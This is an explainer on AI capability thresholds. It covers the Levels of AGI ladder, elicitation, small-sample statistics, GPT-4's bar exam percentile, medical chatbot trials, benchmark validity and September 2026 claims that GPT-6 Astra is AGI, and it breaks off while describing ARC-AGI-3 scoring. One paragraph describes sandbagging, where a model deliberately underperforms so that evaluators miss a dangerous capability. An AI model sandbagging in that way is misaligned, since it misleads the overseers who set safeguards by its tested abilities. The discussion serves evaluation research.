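# "Competency" thresholds for AI: what they mean and why claims that a model has crossed one are hard to evaluate

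## What a capability threshold is, and what it means to say a model has crossed one

A capability threshold is a stated level of capability at which a label, a safeguard or a legal duty applies to an AI model. A capability is something a model can do under suitable conditions, whether or not it does it in a given test. AI companies write capability thresholds into their safety policies, researchers use them to grade progress, and some legislators have begun to attach duties to them. Examples include "Expert level", "Critical cybersecurity capability" and "automated research intern".

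Most of these models are large language models, which learn from large amounts of text to predict what comes next and can then answer questions, write software and operate other programs. Developers train a model and then test it to find out what it can do, rather than designing each ability in advance, so a statement that a model has crossed a threshold is an empirical claim. The claim usually reaches the public as one sentence, but it rests on a series of inferences, any of which can be wrong even when the test results are accurate.

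### Three kinds of threshold

Many thresholds, such as "competent", "expert" and "PhD-level", compare a model with people. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* (2025), a guide for policymakers, includes two examples, OpenAI's description of GPT-4 as showing "human-level performance" on graduate exams and Anthropic's description of Claude as capable of "graduate-level reasoning". The kind of person used for comparison varies a good deal. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) uses a "well-educated adult" and scores models from 0% to 100%, where 100% means artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for a system at least as capable as a human at most tasks.

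Other thresholds are risk tiers, which mark the point at which a model could contribute to serious harm. They appear in safety frameworks, the published policies in which developers link capability thresholds to safeguards. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They argue that a good framework has measurable proxies for risk and for how well the safeguards work. If the risk proxy reaches a set value, the safeguard proxy must also reach a set value. They found that actual thresholds often depend on words such as "severe" or "acceptable", with no measurable condition attached. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. The wording still matters legally, because California's SB-53 allows fines of up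 to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework, although it remains unclear what would count as a violation.

A developer can also set itself a goal and later announce that it has reached it. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) reviews nine conceptions of AGI, including the one in OpenAI's charter: "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI's later goal of an "automated research intern" is narrower. Developers have different incentives with goals than with risk tiers, because meeting a goal earns them credit, while reaching a risk tier obliges them to add safeguards (though it may also advertise how strong the model is). In both cases, the developer commonly sets the threshold, chooses the evidence and decides whether the model has crossed the threshold.

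### The "Levels of AGI" ladder

Morris and her co-authors, who worked at Google DeepMind, did more than review other people's definitions. They built a ladder of their own, which is a useful specimen because it puts numbers on words that companies tend to use loosely. It grades systems by depth, meaning how well they do a task compared with people, and by breadth, meaning whether they handle one clearly scoped task ("narrow") or a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills ("general"). Above a level 0 for software without AI, the rungs and the 2023 examples are these:

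| Level | Standard | Narrow examples | General examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | Simple rule-based systems | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa; language models on short essays and simple coding | None yet |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None yet |
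| 4. Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None yet |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than 100% of humans | AlphaFold, Stockfish | None yet |

A general system counts as "Competent AGI" when it reaches the 50th percentile on most cognitive tasks. A more recent survey, *Defining AI Agents* (2026), lists level 4 as "Exceptional".

A model's percentile depends on which adults it is compared with. Morris and colleagues specify a sample of people who possess the relevant skill, so a test of English writing would compare a model only with adults who are literate and fluent in English. It is rarely this clear who has a skill. People who have just finished a beginners' programming course can program, and so can engineers with ten years' experience, but the median of the first group is far below that of the second. A model that falls between the two medians is "Competent"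 or not depending on whom the tester recruited. Morris and colleagues rate the image generator DALL-E 2 as "Expert" because its pictures are better than most people can draw. Most people are not skilled at drawing, so that comparison does not show that the model reaches the 90th percentile of those who are.

The choice of tasks is even less settled. Morris and colleagues criticise an earlier definition, by Shane Legg (a co-author of the ladder) and Ben Goertzel, for leaving unclear "what tasks?" and "which people?". But they acknowledge that their own scheme does not say which tasks make up generality, what share of them a system must master, or whether some are compulsory. They propose no benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks with a scoring rule), and expect only that the required share will be "very high" and probably short of 100%. They also leave open whether the people in the comparison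 may use tools. *Defining AI Agents* summarises a criticism by Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel, who object that the ladder gives generality only two values and propose five levels of breadth instead. The objection seems right, because a system that reaches the human median on 60% of tasks and one that reaches it on 95% both do so on "most" tasks.

### From a score to a consequence

Any claim that a model has crossed a threshold involves five steps. A test produces a score. The score contributes to an indicator, a measurable result that stands in for the capability the threshold describes. Someone then infers the capability from the indicator, compares it with the threshold, and decides what follows, such as a new label or a stricter safeguard.

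A driving test has the same structure. A learner drives for forty minutes beside an examiner, and the score is the three minor faults the examiner notes. The indicator is the ability to complete similar routes with few faults. The capability it indicates is handling a car in traffic, the threshold is handling it well enough to drive alone, and the consequence is a licence.

If the roads happened to be empty that morning, and the learner would have made twenty faults on an ordinary day, the score misstates the indicator. If the learner has rehearsed the local test routes until every junction is familiar, the indicator is genuine, since this person will pass on those routes every time, but it no longer tracks the capability. A nervous learner has the opposite problem and fails despite being able to drive. Someone who drives well in town by daylight may still fall short of the threshold, because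 driving alone includes motorways, fog and ice, and the test had none of them. The licence may be a mistake even for an excellent driver if that driver drinks, because the test measured only skill.

Each of these failures has a counterpart in AI evaluation. A report from the US standards agency NIST, AI 800-3, addresses the link between score and indicator. It separates a model's accuracy on a benchmark's own questions from its "generalized accuracy" beyond them, and uses statistical models to estimate the second. For the next link, Stanford HAI advises policymakers to ask what the claim is, what the test measured, and whether the two match. High accuracy in arithmetic supports the claim that a model can serve as a calculator, but gives very little support to the claim that it is intelligent. Psychologists use the term "construct validity" for the degree to which a test measures what it is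 said to measure.

The later links depend more on how a company words its policy than on measurement. If the threshold is defined only as "severe", no amount of testing can show whether a model has crossed it. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" even for steps as large as pausing development, so a company could acknowledge that a model has crossed a threshold and still be free to do little about it.

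### Competence and performance

Chomsky's *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965) distinguishes competence, a speaker's knowledge of the language, from performance, the use of that language in actual situations. People abandon sentences halfway through without having forgotten their grammar. They also stumble over phrases that the grammar permits, such as "the man who the boy who the students recognized pointed out", because of memory limits and other factors unrelated to their knowledge of English. Performance would directly reflect competence only in an idealised speaker without such limits.

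Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, applied the distinction to machines, using research on infants and animals to warn that a failure may reflect an obstacle to performance rather than a lack of competence. Babies stare longer at an object that floats without support, which suggests that they know something about gravity and drop their toys because they have poor control of their hands. Removing an obstacle can also confirm a difference in competence. Chimpanzees cannot pronounce English, so researchers taught one of them, Nim Chimpsky, sign language; he learned some words and short phrases but never the syntax. Firestone recommends equalising the obstacles when comparing people with machines, by giving the machine human limits, giving people the machine's limits, or fitting the task to each. Human sight, for example, is sharp only at the centre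 of gaze, while an image classifier may receive the whole photograph in uniform detail.

"Competence" in this literature is close to what AI evaluators call capability, but employers use the word for something more demanding. A competent accountant does the work reliably across the situations in which it arises, including messy ones. A model could be able to prepare accounts, and perform well on a test of it, without being competent in that sense. Labels like "competent" and "expert" encourage readers to assume the employer's meaning.

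A test result can overstate or understate ability. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, compare this to a student who passes by cheating and one who fails by freezing, and they complain that AI researchers guard against the first error but overlook the second. In one of their examples, an earlier study had found that people were better than language models at matching verbs to subjects in long nested sentences. However, the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received none. When Andrew Lampinen put a few worked examples in the prompt, the models did as well as the people or better.

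Another of their cases is harder to settle. Taylor Webb and colleagues reported that language models match average human scores on analogies between strings of letters. Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell shuffled the alphabet, saw the models' scores drop, and concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb's group replied that the shuffled puzzles require counting positions, which the models did badly when they couldn't run code. Both sides accept that the scores dropped, but they disagree about whether counting is part of the ability or a separate skill that the puzzles also require. Testing models on the same puzzles again would not settle that.

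Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, offer a definition meant to handle both errors. Roughly, a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed if it "tried", though they do not assume that models have intentions. More exactly, a model can do X if, under some set of background conditions, it reliably succeeds at X across suitable tasks when the best explanation of its output is that it is directed at doing X.

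They explain each clause of the definition with the example of a man named Kevin, who may or may not be able to tell Ming vases from forgeries. One correct verdict could be luck, so the definition requires reliability. Kevin may fail in a dim room and still have the ability, so the definition requires only that he succeed under some set of conditions. It includes a clause about explanation because Kevin might get every vase right by memorising the labels, or by sorting worn vases from well-kept ones when the forgeries happen to be worn.

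For models, Harding and Sharadin propose checking that clause by changing the question. If a model answers 57 to "What is 23 + 34?" by adding, its answer should change when 23 is replaced with 24 and stay the same when the plus sign is replaced with the word "plus". A model instructed to always output 57 would fail the first check. Researchers have found real models that fail this kind of check. BERT, an early language model, scored highly on tests of whether one sentence follows from another, largely by using rules of thumb such as treating shared words as a sign that it does. Its scores fell when researchers wrote examples on which those rules gave the wrong answer.

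The check could mistake consistent sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on a test, for inability, an error that matters for risk tiers. For example, a model that always answered one less than the true sum would respond to both changes exactly as an adding model does. The procedure would count it as trying and failing, and wrongly conclude that it could not add. Harding and Sharadin accept that behaviour alone may not be enough to determine what a model is doing, and that evaluators may have to examine its internal workings.

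### How the conditions of a test shape the verdict

If a model has a capability whenever it can succeed under some set of conditions, a test's result can depend on how hard the tester looks for those conditions. This search is called elicitation, and it uses prompts, tools, training and repeated attempts to bring out the model's best performance. Millière and Rathkopf point out that the same model can fail a problem when allowed little reasoning text and solve it when allowed more. A best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), which appears on the website of Singapore's AI Safety Institute, includes elicitation experiments in the design of a test. However, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which sought comments on draft guidance until March 2026, describes consistent evaluation practices as "only beginning to emerge".

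Much of the elicitation comes from the harness, the software that supplies a model's prompts, tools, memory and error recovery. Harding and Sharadin treat this software as part of the background conditions, but they allow that a complex enough harness in effect makes a new model. The claim that a model crossed a threshold can therefore be true of the model inside its developer's harness and false of the same model as customers use it. For example, Morris and colleagues rate DALL-E 2 "Expert" on the ladder in theory but perhaps only "Competent" in practice, because most users cannot write the prompts that produce its best pictures.

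A model's training data may also contain the test questions or answers, which is called contamination. The model is then like the learner who has memorised the test route. Researchers studying causal reasoning found that GPT-4 had largely memorised a standard set of cause-and-effect pairs, so a high score on that set was poor evidence that it could reason about causes.

Testing a claim that refers to human performance requires human participants. A human baseline is the measured performance of a defined group of people on the same tasks as the model. In *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance*, Cowley, Natter and colleagues (2022) argue that rigorously comparing humans and algorithms on the same task supports accurate claims about an algorithm's success. Without a baseline, calling a model "expert level" compares it only with an assumption about how experts perform. Some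 thresholds instead concern uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with a model than without it. A model can provide uplift on a task it cannot do alone. Harding and Sharadin note, for example, that inexperienced programmers might be able to create malware using a model that cannot create it by itself.

Evaluators rule a threshold in by showing that a model has reached it, and rule it out by showing that the model has not. On Harding and Sharadin's definition, ruling out is much harder. An evaluator can rule a capability in by finding one set of conditions in which the model reliably succeeds, but ruling it out requires a claim about every set of conditions, including harnesses nobody has built yet. It can therefore be very hard to show that a model lacks a dangerous capability. For a general label such as "Competent AGI", ruling out is easier than ruling in, because Morris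 and colleagues need only find tasks that people can typically do and the system cannot.

### What a small test can settle

Suppose a threshold has a pass mark of 50%, and a model passes 12 of 20 tasks. That is 60%, apparently above the mark. But the 20 tasks are a sample of all the tasks the tester might have set, and another 20 would have given a somewhat different result. A 95% confidence interval expresses that uncertainty: over many repetitions of the test, 95% of the intervals calculated in this way would contain the true success rate. One standard formula is the Wilson interval, which *CogniLoad* (2025), a reasoning benchmark, uses for its error bars:

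$$\frac{\hat{p} + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p}) + z^2/(4n)}{n}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

$\hat{p}$ is the observed rate (0.6), $n$ is the number of tasks (20), and $z$ is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The result is (0.696 ± 0.235) / 1.192, or about 39% to 78%. The 50% pass mark is well inside that range, so the result does not show whether the model meets it. With 20 tasks, the whole interval would be above 50% only if the model passed 15 or more, and below 50% only if it passed 5 or fewer. With 60 passes out of 100, the same observed rate, the lower end of the interval would be just above 50%.

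Tests of advanced abilities are often about this small, because good tasks take a lot of work to write. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, mention a mathematics competition with 15 problems and a machine-learning benchmark with 75 tasks. Their simulations show that the textbook interval, the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, is too narrow at such sizes. If a model passes 20 out of 20 tasks, the interval has zero width, which wrongly implies that the model's true pass rate is certain to be 100%. They recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one, and *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) also chooses Wilson for pass-or-fail tests. Even a correct interval accounts only for chance in which tasks were sampled. It would be just as narrow if the tasks were the wrong ones or the model had seen them in training.

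The second calculation concerns repeated attempts. A model that succeeds at a task 20% of the time fails ten independent attempts in a row with probability 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, so it succeeds at least once about 89% of the time. Whether such a model "can do" the task depends on how much harm a failure does. Someone trying to break into a computer may be able to tolerate nine failures, while a pharmacist filling a prescription can't tolerate any. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) counts a task as within a model's capability only if the chance of success is above a reliability floor, to exclude "lucky guesses", and the right floor depends on the use.

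The 89% figure also holds only if the attempts are independent and something picks out the one that worked. If a model scores 20% because it always solves one task in five and never solves the others, its score after ten attempts is still 20%.

A run of failures does little to rule out a capability. If a model fails all 20 attempts at a task, the Wilson interval for its true success rate still reaches about 16%. A model with a true success rate of 16% would have a more than 80% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts.

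## Passing professional exams and expert-level tests

Professional exams look like natural thresholds because a licensing body has already set the pass mark and thousands of people have taken the same test. When OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023, it said the model had passed a simulated version of the bar exam, which American law graduates take to become lawyers, with a score "around the top 10% of test takers". Newspapers and legal scholars repeated the figure, and OpenAI's statement became perhaps the best-known claim that a language model had reached a professional standard.

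### The bar exam and the 90th percentile

Casetext, a legal technology company, and CodeX, a research centre at Stanford, tested GPT-4 on the bar exam. It scored 298 out of 400, with 158 on the multiple-choice half and 140 on the essays. Most states that use this version of the exam set the pass mark at 270. Stanford Law School's *GPT-4 Passes the Bar Exam* (2023) puts GPT-4 in the 90th percentile and quotes the researchers' description of the result as "a watershed moment". One of the researchers, Pablo Arredondo, co-founded Casetext, so he had a commercial interest in the result.

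The percentile is much less well documented than the score. In *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, Martínez (2024) found that OpenAI's technical report gives no source for it. The organisation that writes the exam does not publish percentiles. A footnote in the testers' draft paper mentions a chart "generally available online", and the best-known such charts come from Illinois, whose own exam was similar. The Illinois chart for February 2019 puts a score of 300 at the 90th percentile.

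Most people who take the bar exam in February are retaking it after failing in July. In Illinois in February 2021, for example, 426 repeaters and 284 first-timers took it. The median score is about 264 on the February chart and 282 on the July chart. GPT-4's score is at about the 68th percentile on the July chart.

Martínez then estimated where the same score would fall among people taking the exam for the first time, and among those of them who passed:

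| Comparison group | Overall | Multiple choice | Essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| February test-takers, Illinois | 90th | 95th | 69th |
| July test-takers, Illinois | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time test-takers | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| First-time test-takers who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

The last row follows from the one above it. About 31% of first-timers score below the pass mark of 270, and about 62% score below GPT-4. So about 31% of first-timers pass but score below GPT-4, which is 45% of the 69% who pass. (Martínez's abstract gives 48%, his table's figure for a score of 300.) Both lower rows assume that scores follow a bell curve, with a spread that he had to infer from other data. The July figure doesn't depend on this assumption, and it is already far below the 90th percentile.

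The right comparison group depends on the claim. "Top 10% of test takers" suggests a comparison with the ordinary candidates who take the bar exam in July. A claim that GPT-4 is as good as a lawyer calls for a comparison with people who passed, but their scores partly reflect how soon they stopped studying, because a candidate gains almost nothing by scoring above the pass mark.

The essay marks are also doubtful. The testers compared GPT-4's essays with published "good" answers from Maryland, but the marks those answers received are unknown, and the testers did not report using an official marking guide. The markers were lawyers without the training that bar examiners receive. If they were too generous by nine points, GPT-4's essays would fall below the 5th percentile of those who passed. On the multiple-choice half, Martínez reproduced the testers' result almost exactly, with 75.6% correct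 against their 75.7%, but the score varied greatly with the prompt. GPT-4 got 70.9% with a bare request to answer the question, which is the 48th percentile of those who passed, and 79.5% with worked examples, which is the 82nd.

The original researchers rejected Martínez's conclusion when the paper first circulated in 2023, according to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?*. Martínez does agree with them that GPT-4 passed, because the essay marks would have to be wildly wrong to erase its 28-point margin. He also thinks the improvement on GPT-3.5, the previous model, was impressive.

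Even an undisputed percentile would not establish how well a model can do legal work. The exam covers general principles rather than the law of any one state, and it uses multiple-choice questions, which are not part of legal practice. People also sit it without books, while a model has been trained on a large body of legal text. Licensing bodies can accept these limitations for human candidates, because someone who has finished law school and learned this much law can usually also interview a client and notice when a document is missing. Nobody has shown that a language model with the same legal knowledge is likely to have those other abilities.

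### When members of the public use the model

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) examined that last point directly in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. Language models now get nearly perfect scores on medical licensing exams, and the study tested whether that knowledge helps people at home decide what to do about symptoms.

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, very severe headache, and agreed on the right course of action for each, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms. The researchers recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and randomly assigned each to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly internet search or their own knowledge. Each of the four groups produced 600 responses.

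Given the scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. They did about as well as the control group at choosing an action but worse at naming a relevant condition, where the control group's odds of success were 1.76 times theirs.

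Information was lost in both directions between participants and models. In conversation with participants, the three models mentioned a relevant condition only 66% to 73% of the time. The researchers read 30 of the transcripts and found that in 16 of them the opening message left out information the model needed. Even when the model did mention a correct condition, people often left it out of their answer. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Of the conditions participants finally listed, 38.7% were correct, so participants were only slightly better than chance at choosing among the suggestions. The models were also inconsistent. When two people described a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, the model advised one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

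In the trial by Bean and colleagues, people using online searches or their own judgement were better at naming conditions than those using AI, but the trial found no such difference in deciding where to seek care, which arguably matters more. The team's website summarises the result more broadly, saying that people are better off with online searches or their own judgement. The participants were also acting out a written scenario. Real patients might try harder, but they would also have to work out for themselves which symptoms to mention.

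One objection to the trial is that its models are old, since it ran from August to October 2024. The paper reporting the trial says that newer models would probably do better on medical benchmarks, but expresses doubt that this would necessarily help users. In Business Standard's *AI health chatbots won't make you better at diagnosing yourself*, a family doctor on the team says that studies of newer systems suggest the same problems remain. The evidence for this is thin, because nobody appears to have published a repeat of the trial with a 2026 model, and the newer studies measure other things.

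*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* examined a consumer product that OpenAI launched in January 2026. In about 52% of emergencies, the product recommended less urgent care than the patient needed. But the test used written cases and no human users. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) objects that the test also forced the product to answer with a single letter and forbade it to ask questions. Accuracy rose by 6.4 percentage points when the format was closer to a normal conversation, so in this case part of the measured failure came from the exam format.

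Two other studies suggest that chatbot design can partly fix this communication problem. Participants in *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025) preferred a chatbot that asked about their circumstances to one that rarely did. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026), which the Google Health App offered to 5,960 American adults, compared a minimally prompted chatbot with structured assistants that help people prepare for a doctor's appointment. Users of the structured assistants more often felt prepared and confident about what to ask. Neither result shows that users would identify their condition or seek the right care.

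The clearest sign that results depend on who uses the model comes from a trial in Kenya of GPT-4o, one of the three models in the British trial. WEMU's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) reports that the trial covered nearly 10,000 patient visits at 16 clinics. Half of the clinicians had the model check their notes and warn them of possible mistakes, while the other half worked without it. A panel of six family doctors judged that clinicians with the tool made better diagnoses and treatment plans. Clinicians can recognise a good suggestion and know what to write in the notes, whereas the British participants struggled with both. Yet the trial found no statistically significant change in patients' outcomes. Serious failures are so rare in primary care that, according to one of the researchers, a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a difference.

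### Construct validity

Adam Mahdi, the British trial's senior author, told the University of Oxford (2026) that the trial shows why construct validity matters. Researchers usually judge construct validity from several kinds of evidence, and the two exam cases illustrate the main ones.

Content validity is how fully a test covers the ability it is meant to measure. The bar exam has questions on contracts but none in which a client misremembers the date, so it leaves out part of what lawyers do. Ecological validity is how closely the test resembles the setting in which people will use the ability. A complete case history written by doctors is very different from a worried person's message that says "my head really hurts".

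Predictive validity is whether scores predict later performance, and Bean and colleagues measured it directly. They took 236 questions about the medical conditions in their scenarios from MedQA, a benchmark of medical exam questions. The models' scores on these questions barely correlated with how well people did when using the models, and in several cases a model scored above 80% on the questions while its users scored below 20%. The researchers also replaced the participants with language models playing patients. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people, and their results in each scenario did not predict which conditions real people would identify.

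A test has convergent validity if its scores agree with those of other tests of the same ability. GPT-4's bar result looks odd by this standard. Its overall percentile on the bar exam, which is half essays, was about 80 points higher than GPT-3.5's. But it did not improve on GPT-3.5 in three other exams that involve writing, and it scored no higher than the 22nd percentile on one of them, in English literature. Martínez treats this mismatch as a further reason to doubt the bar essay marks.

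Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, examined how well AI researchers attend to such questions when they build benchmarks. They started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, mostly published between 2018 and 2024, and used keywords to narrow these to 2,189. A language model screened out many of those, and 29 experts read the remainder and kept 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark. The experts recorded how each paper defined the ability it tested, chose the tasks, scored the answers and interpreted the results.

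About 78% of the papers defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models, so readers of most papers couldn't tell whether a difference was real or due to chance. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks, about a third compared models with a human baseline, and just over half included an argument that their benchmark was a valid measure.

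The review has weaknesses too. When two experts read the same paper, their agreement was only moderate (0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The review also covers conference papers, so it leaves out many tests that AI companies build and run themselves, including some they use for safety decisions. Those tests may be better or worse than the ones reviewed.

Its eight recommendations to benchmark designers are to:

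- define the ability
- measure nothing else along with it
- choose representative tasks
- admit the limits of reused data
- prepare for contamination
- use statistics
- study the errors
- argue explicitly that the test is valid

The advice about reused data applies particularly to exams. AIME, an American mathematics competition, forbids calculators, so its problems use numbers that are easy to work with by hand. A model's score on it would not show whether the model makes mistakes with large numbers.

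These recommendations concern single tests. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2025), Ryan Kearns, a co-author of the review, combines two existing methods to try to extract capabilities from many benchmark scores at once. An example with children illustrates the reason for combining them. Suppose a researcher tests children aged four to fourteen on reading, arithmetic and throwing a ball. Older children do better at all three, so the scores rise and fall together, and a researcher who ignored age might conclude that one general talent lies behind reading and ball-throwing.

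Psychologists use latent factor models to infer hidden abilities from patterns in test scores. When this method is applied to language models, the "ability" it finds is mostly size, because larger models do better at almost everything, much as older children do. A rival method from computer science predicts scores from scaling laws, the regular relationship between a model's size and its performance. However, it makes no allowance for measurement error, so it treats quirks of particular benchmarks as abilities.

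Kearns's model uses a language model's size to help predict its capabilities, then uses those capabilities to predict its benchmark scores, with some allowance for error. He fitted it to results from a public leaderboard of open models. It explained the scores more simply than the latent factor model did, and predicted results on benchmarks left out of the fitting more accurately than the scaling method did.

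This improves on treating each score as a capability. But it shows only that scores on some tests agree with scores on others, and every test on the leaderboard could miss the same skill, such as dealing with a confused patient. It also requires the size of each model, which the leading companies often keep secret.

### What "PhD-level" adds to a score

Companies often support claims of advanced scientific ability with scores on GPQA, a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Experts with PhDs answer only 65% of the questions correctly. Stanford HAI examines three claims that people base on a high score.

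The narrowest claim is that the model can answer graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, and GPQA scores mostly support it. The second claim, that the model can answer specialised scientific questions in general, needs evidence from other fields, such as medicine and engineering, and from open-ended questions. The third claim is that the model has general graduate-level reasoning. Stanford HAI finds GPQA largely insufficient to support this claim. Developers would also need to show, for instance, that GPQA scores correlate with results on real graduate exams and on reasoning tasks outside science.

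"PhD-level" can mean any of the three, and listeners may take it to mean something stronger. A doctorate certifies that someone has done original research, which usually involves several years of choosing a question, replacing methods that fail and persuading sceptical examiners. GPQA tests almost none of this. A model that scores 90% on it has beaten the experts at answering the questions, so "PhD-level" understates that performance while implying other abilities that the test barely measures. The lack of evidence from GPQA doesn't mean that a model can't do research, but proving a new theorem or designing an experiment that works would be far better evidence of research ability than its score.

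### What exam scores do predict

Defenders of exams can reply that exams at least rank models in the right order, as the bar exam did for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Martínez places GPT-3.5 at about the 2nd percentile of first-time candidates and GPT-4 at the 62nd, and no plausible change in the marking would reverse that order.

A 2026 comparison gives the reply some further support. According to TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments*, three general models did better than two specialised clinical tools on 500 exam questions from MedQA and 500 items from HealthBench, which compares answers with the views of expert clinicians. The general models also did better on 100 real queries from doctors, where twelve clinicians reviewed the answers without knowing which system had written them.

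| System | MedQA | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.4% | 79.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 94.2% | 88.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.2% | 77.0 |
| OpenEvidence | 89.6% | 62.6 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 88.4% | 61.3 |

The exam separated the two groups correctly, but it would have been a poor guide to choosing between individual systems. Claude beat OpenEvidence by three questions out of 500 on the exam, which could easily be luck, but by more than 14 points on HealthBench. The two best systems also swapped places on HealthBench. The British trial gives another reason for caution. Command R+ was the worst of the trial's three models at naming conditions when tested without users, but it mentioned a relevant condition to users slightly more often than the others (the margins of error overlap).

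Rankings lose their value as a test saturates, meaning the best models' scores bunch together. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) reports a study that found high or very high saturation in 29 of 60 widely used benchmarks. The rate was not much lower for benchmarks less than two years old (42.9%) than for those more than five years old (54.5%).

Humanity's Last Exam, a test of hard questions across many disciplines, shows how quickly scores can rise. When Phan and colleagues published it in January 2025, the best model scored 8%. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 with tools, so some of the rise may come from the harness. The exam's makers have since issued a refined set of 1,000 questions, on which the testing firm Artificial Analysis measured 68% for Claude Opus 5.5 in October 2026. The exam can still distinguish between models, but at this rate it probably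 won't for long.

The other defence of exams, that passing shows a minimum level of knowledge, is stronger. A model that passes the bar exam knows a good deal of law, whichever candidates it is compared with, provided it did not memorise the questions. Models do significantly worse on newly written questions resembling those in GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems, and *Measuring what Matters* gives contamination (test questions appearing in the training data) as the likely reason.

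A minimum standard is useful mainly for deciding what to test next. A model that cannot recognise meningitis from a complete case history is not worth trying on patients. If a model can, Bean and colleagues recommend first testing it with ordinary people on written scenarios, then running increasingly realistic trials if the results are good.

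## Claims that GPT-6 Astra marks the arrival of AGI

In September 2026, technology executives announced that artificial general intelligence (AGI) had arrived with GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September. Commentators most often cited the model's 99.9% score on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark. No examiner could confirm or reject the executives' claim because AGI has no agreed pass mark, unlike a professional exam, where someone other than the AI developer sets one.

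### Who made the claim

At a press briefing on the day GPT-6 Astra launched, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that people looking back in a couple of years would date the creation of AGI to about this time, "and I think it might be about this model". Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra As AI Race Intensifies* quotes a firmer remark from him, first reported by The Verge: "For me personally, I do think we're there". *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Fried, 2026) reports that Brockman left users to decide whether Astra qualifies as AGI and ended the briefing with the words quoted in its headline.

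OpenAI's president said at an official briefing that they personally believed the AGI era had arrived, but the company did not make the claim in writing. Its written announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, calls the model the world's "most intelligent and aligned" and uses "AGI" only in the names of benchmarks. This difference explains why press reports contradict each other. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* says OpenAI declared the AGI era, while Entrepreneur's *AI Benchmark Scores Don't Tell the Whole Story* says OpenAI never made the claim. OpenAI therefore got the publicity without having to say which definition of AGI it was using.

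Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, was less guarded. The Tribune's *Nvidia Chief Jensen Huang declares arrival of AGI* reproduces his post on X, in which he wrote that "AGI has arrived", that OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia processors, and that 400,000 more are coming. The post is weak evidence about Astra. Huang sells those processors, and he had already said in March that AGI existed, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI claims GPT-6 Astra is an ethereal 'Alien Mind' with AGI-like qualities*. TechRadar's *Jensen Huang once again declares that 'AGI has arrived'* reports that he had also recently dismissed the term as effectively meaningless.

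### How ARC-AGI-3 works

The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit founded by François Chollet and Mike Knoop, tests how well AI systems learn things they have not seen before. The foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes its latest benchmark, a set of 135 small turn-based games on a grid of coloured cells. The player can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the goal. One game is a maze with guards and moving patrols, and the player has to work out by experiment what the pieces do and what counts as winning. The designers left out words, numbers and conventions such as green meaning "go", so that general knowledge would help little.

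The score measures efficiency as well as success. Ten members of the public tried each game. For each level, the foundation took the players who completed it and used the number of actions that the median player needed as the human baseline, $h$. If a model completes the level in $a$ actions, its score for the level is

$$S = \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

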